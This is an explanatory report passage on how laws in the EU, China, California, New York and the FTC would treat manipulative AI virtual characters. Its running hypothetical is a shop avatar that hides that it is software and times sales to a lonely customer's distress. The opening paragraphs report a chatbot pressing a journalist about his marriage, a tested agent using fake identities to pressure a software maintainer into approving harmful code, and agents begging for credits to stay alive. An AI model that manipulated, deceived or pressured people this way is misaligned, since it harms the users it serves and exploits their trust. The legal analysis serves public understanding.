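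Harm can also come from imitating a role. A language model has learned from text how villains, jealous lovers and swindlers talk, and when it plays one of them it may treat the user as that character would. Vader's remark about Spanish is the clearest example. Models can also slip into a role that nobody assigned. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife, while he tried to return to ordinary searching. Microsoft had built a search assistant and had nothing to gain from this. The chatbot had no body or voice, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the journalist could close the window.

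In the third route, manipulation is a means to some other goal. An agent may find that deceiving or pressuring a person who is in the way is the quickest way to finish its task. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test, which had no body, had used fake online identities to try to pressure a real software maintainer into approving harmful code, but that the maintainer refused. The begging in Emergence World was also a means to another goal, since the agents needed credits to stay alive, but its targets were software.

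Of the three routes, only imitation of a role has been observed in a virtual world with human users, and the harm was slight. (Fortnite is a borderline virtual world, because a match lasts less than half an hour.) The lack of examples of the other two is weak evidence that they are rare, because subtle misbehavior is less likely to be shared. Players posted clips of Vader's outrageous remarks within hours, but they would have nothing to post if a friendly innkeeper became slightly better at making people stay.

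## What the law requires of a manipulative virtual character

An operator can break the law by running a manipulative character, even if nobody meant it to manipulate users. Whether the operator does so depends on where the user lives, what the character is for and how much the user loses. Lawmakers mostly had chatbots in mind, so applying their rules to a character with a body takes some guesswork.

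### A shop assistant who waits for a bad evening

Suppose a retailer sells houses in a virtual world that people enter with headsets. Its shop assistant, Marco, looks and sounds like a man in his thirties and never mentions that he is software. The retailer bought him from a developer, and his software estimates customers' moods from their gaze and voices. One customer, a lonely woman of 40, drops in most evenings to chat. One evening she tells him, her voice shaking, that her sister has stopped answering her calls. Marco offers her a beach house with room for guests for €900, and she buys it.

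### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Since February 2025, its Article 5(1)(a) has banned some manipulative systems, but only when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
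4. This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The developer sold the system and the retailer uses it, so both meet the first condition.

Marco's techniques probably meet the second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe almost the same case as manipulation, in which an advertiser secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Marco also doesn't say he is software, which may be deceptive because it lets him pass as human.

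The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, such as when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or the rewards it receives in training. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The third condition requires evidence that the timing made a difference. Suppose the retailer's records show that customers accept 3% of Marco's offers on ordinary evenings and 12% when he waits until they are distressed. If the customers and houses are otherwise alike, about nine of every 12 sales to distressed customers were due to the timing. These figures can't prove that this woman's purchase was one of the nine, but the authorities need only a plausible causal link. When manipulation is personalised, they may look at its effect on a particular person.

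The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. If the woman has a decent salary, losing €900 once probably doesn't qualify. It might if Marco sold her a house every month until her savings were gone, or if she grew so dependent on him that her health suffered. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A retailer that used Marco to get an extra €20 from each of a million unhappy customers would make €20 million and might still escape the ban.

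Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission recommends interpreting the ban narrowly, though its guidelines don't bind the courts.

### Why loneliness is not a protected vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission excludes loneliness from these vulnerabilities because anyone can experience it. Exploiting a customer's loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulation.

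The answer would change if the woman were 15, had a mental disability or were deep in debt. Even temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation. In any of these cases, the authorities would not have to show that Marco had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, since the law assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. They would still have to show significant harm, though the Commission accepts that harm that is minor for most adults can be significant for a child.

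### What Marco and the retailer would have to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, gave providers of some older systems until 2 December to put machine-readable marks on the content those systems generate. It did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

That duty covers AI avatars in virtual reality, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The duty does not apply where the character's artificial nature is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A character in a single-player game can be exempt because the player knows nobody else is there, but a realistic figure in an immersive world, like Marco, is not.

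One prominent notice before the first conversation that the character is AI is usually sufficient. A badge reading "assistant" would be too ambiguous, and a line in the terms of use would not be enough. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in sensitive immersive settings and where users may become emotionally attached. Developers must also design characters to disclose that they are AI when a user asks. An AI agent that acts for someone else should also disclose whom it acts for, so the man who told the newcomer in the bar that he liked her coat should tell her which company he represents.

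The retailer must also tell customers that it uses emotion recognition, but the AI Act does not require it to explain why. "This shop uses emotion recognition" could therefore be an adequate notice, even if the shop saves expensive offers for evenings when customers feel worst. European data protection law does require companies to disclose their purposes, but they can do so in a privacy policy that few customers read. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings stricter duties, but the Omnibus postponed those until December 2027.

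The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a shaking voice. Marco also knows about the sister because the woman told him. If he used only her words to time his offer, the retailer would probably not have to give the notice. This gap is important because most people in virtual worlds don't wear headsets.

The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* that Article 50 requires transparency but does not restrict what companies use AI for. Article 50 would not stop a retailer that gave both notices from continuing to time its offers, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a label alone may do little to weaken them. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Large companies face the higher limit and small ones the lower, so a start-up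 with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### European consumer law

The woman's best protection may be the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. Unlike the AI Act, it has no threshold of significant harm. The authorities need only show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise would not have bought. One sign of aggressive selling under the directive is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. It is unclear whether a quarrel with a sister is grave enough, but Marco's software leaves little doubt that the trader knew about it. The directive also entitles consumers to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract.

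The directive protects people only as consumers, though, so it would not help her if Marco had used the same evening to turn her against a political candidate.

The European Commission has concluded that consumer law still has gaps online. According to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025), the Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act covering addictive design and personalisation that takes unfair advantage of people's vulnerabilities, which might include loneliness. The proposal is planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so retailers have no duties under the Act yet.

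### China's rules on human-like services

Five Chinese government agencies published measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that the rules cover "emotional interaction services" and make providers liable.

An assistant that only answered questions about houses might not fit that description, but Marco would be harder to exclude because he spends most evenings keeping a lonely woman company.

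According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify and respond to security risks to users. A user's distress may not count as such a risk. If it did, the provider could hardly claim to have missed it when its own software had detected the distress and used it to make a sale.

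Digital Policy Alert reports that Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave. This matters more for companions that plead with users to stay than for Marco, whose customers can walk out of the shop. A character who stands in the doorway could well breach Article 19.

Other measures, dated 20 March 2026, require companies whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees. According to Latham & Watkins, some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. A system that sells to people according to their mood seems likely to need that review.

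### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as video-game characters that can only discuss the game, not subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

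Lawyers disagree about how much the customer-service exclusion covers. Bass, Berry & Sims considers customer-service bots exempt in *California Companion Chatbot Bill*. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might also cover assistants on ordinary company websites. Marco sells houses, but he also listens to a woman talk about her family night after night, so the retailer would struggle to argue that he does only customer service. The retailer could probably avoid the law by making him less friendly, which might also be better for his customers.

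If the law covers Marco, the operator must clearly notify users that he is artificial, because a reasonable person would take him for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. When it knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them that Marco is artificial and repeat this at least every three hours. The law does not forbid reading users' moods or selling to them when they are upset.

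Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Because the injury must result from the violation, the woman would have to argue that she would not have bought the house if she had known Marco was software. The experiments on labels do not settle that point.

An older Californian law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of what it says, and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Marco hides that he is a bot, but if everything he says about the beach house is true, the retailer may not have deceived the user about the content. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under this law.

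New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember users, ask them unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition doesn't refer to keeping a user's history or starting conversations unprompted. Marco would fit New York's definition if he asked the woman how she was coping with her sister's silence. New York also exempts systems that businesses use solely for customer service. Adults as well as children must get a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

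### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without a special law on AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Marco's pretence might be deceptive if customers give more weight to a recommendation from a person.

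The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The woman could hardly avoid a technique she didn't know about. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the retailer that took €20 from each of a million customers would face more legal risk under this test than under the AI Act. Emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the same policy, so the FTC could pursue the retailer more easily over the money than over the distress.

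The FTC also cannot normally fine a company the first time it breaks this general rule, and consumers cannot sue under it themselves.

### Enforcement against companion companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The questions included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so the orders are not evidence that the companies broke the law.

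In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had processed the data without a proper legal basis, given users an inadequate privacy notice and failed to check their ages.

The authority did not fine Luka for making people attached to a character. A company could have sold the same companion if it had obtained valid consent, checked ages and written a clear privacy notice. Data protection law may still be useful against Marco, because he can't time an offer to a customer's distress without processing information about that distress.

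### Who would be liable

The European and Californian rules divide responsibility differently. The table assumes that California's law covers Marco.

| Company | Under the EU's AI Act | Under California's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that sells Marco | Must build in the disclosure and must not market a system that breaks the ban | No clear duty unless it also runs the service |
| Retailer that uses him | Must disclose emotion recognition and must not use him in a way that breaks the ban | Probably the operator |
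| Owner of the virtual world | No duty if it only hosts him | Possibly an operator too |
| Brand that pays an advertising agency to use him | No duty if it leaves all decisions about AI to the agency | No clear duty |

A retailer that modified Marco and launched him under its own name would take on a developer's duties as well. The owner of the virtual world may not be responsible under the AI Act, because the European Commission does not hold companies responsible under it for merely passing on AI content that others create, though other European laws may. California's law defines an operator as anyone who makes available a platform that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". Read literally, that could include a company such as Linden Lab if residents of Second Life ran companions there, though a court might prefer a narrower reading.

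The AI Act is harder to enforce against individuals. Someone who uses a ready-made agent to torment a former partner, with no professional or financial motive, is exempt from the duties the Act places on a retailer, though criminal and harassment law can still apply. A swindler who regularly makes money from his agent isn't exempt, but the authorities have to find him before they can enforce the Act against him.

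### What no law clearly reaches

Suppose Marco mocked the woman for having no friends and she went home in tears without buying anything. The AI Act's ban would probably not apply, because it requires him to have distorted her behaviour. Consumer law would be hard to apply without a purchase, and California's companion law does not prohibit insults. She might sue under the general law on injury or harassment, but courts developed that law for human conduct, and she would have to show that a company was responsible for words nobody had chosen. The law therefore barely covers abuse that does not manipulate the victim into doing something.

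The couple in Rosenberg's virtual coffeehouse are another difficult case. They never speak to the user, so it isn't clear that they "interact" with her as the European disclosure duty uses the word. They do respond to changes in her pupils, which is a kind of exchange, but she doesn't know it is happening. If they look realistic enough, the rule on deep fakes may apply instead, and the company that uses them would have to label them. The European Commission extends that rule to convincing figures of people who do not exist. Cartoonish avatars would be less likely to qualify.

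In the United States, these laws would probably also not stop a retailer that was open about Marco. He could introduce himself as AI, mention that he reads moods, tell the truth about his houses and still wait until a customer was having a bad evening to make his pitch. The FTC might call this unfair, but the retailer would answer that customers had been warned and could have shopped elsewhere.

### Rosenberg's proposed ban

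In an article for the think tank CEPA, Rosenberg proposed a simpler rule, arguing that regulators should at least ban AI systems from using people's live verbal and emotional reactions to persuade them. He complained that the AI Act dealt with this only peripherally, by limiting real-time biometric sensing.

His rule would apply to Marco even without proof that the woman suffered significant harm. It would cover political persuasion as well as sales, whether Marco had read her distress in her voice or in her words.

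Taken literally, though, it would ban almost any useful conversation about a purchase. If a customer objects that a house is too expensive and the assistant shows her a cheaper one, it has used her verbal reaction to persuade her. A human assistant who ignored the objection would do his job worse without being any more honest.

The same sensing can also help people. A virtual tutor that detects a pupil's frustration can persuade him to try an easier problem before he gives up. A therapist's program might detect that a patient is becoming anxious and encourage her to slow down. Creed and Beale's nutrition coach was meant to persuade people to eat better. The European Commission allows for such uses and would accept a language-learning system that used even subliminal techniques, provided learners knew about them and freely agreed.

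An exemption for teaching and therapy would help, but it would be hard to enforce. A virtual tutor can sell the next course, and a wellbeing companion can recommend a paid subscription. Helping users and selling to them would involve the same cameras and measurements and much of the same software, so an inspector could not tell from the equipment whether a system was comforting a user or looking for a chance to sell her something.

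The inspector could test how the system uses the measurements. He might play Marco the same recorded conversation in a calm voice and in a shaking one, and compare the offers over many trials. If the shaking voice reliably led to an offer of the beach house, the retailer would have to explain why. This test works for voice, gaze and heart rate, because the inspector can change them while keeping the words the same. It works much less well for the words, since a different sentence may deserve a different answer.

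A narrower ban, on using bodily signals to sell or campaign, would therefore be easier to enforce than Rosenberg's. Tutors and therapists could still use those signals, as long as they didn't use them to sell anything. Honest shops would lose little, because an assistant can answer a customer's questions without measuring her pupils. But the ban might not prevent much harm either, because the evidence that such measurements make software more persuasive is still thin, and Marco could still listen to what the woman told him about her sister.
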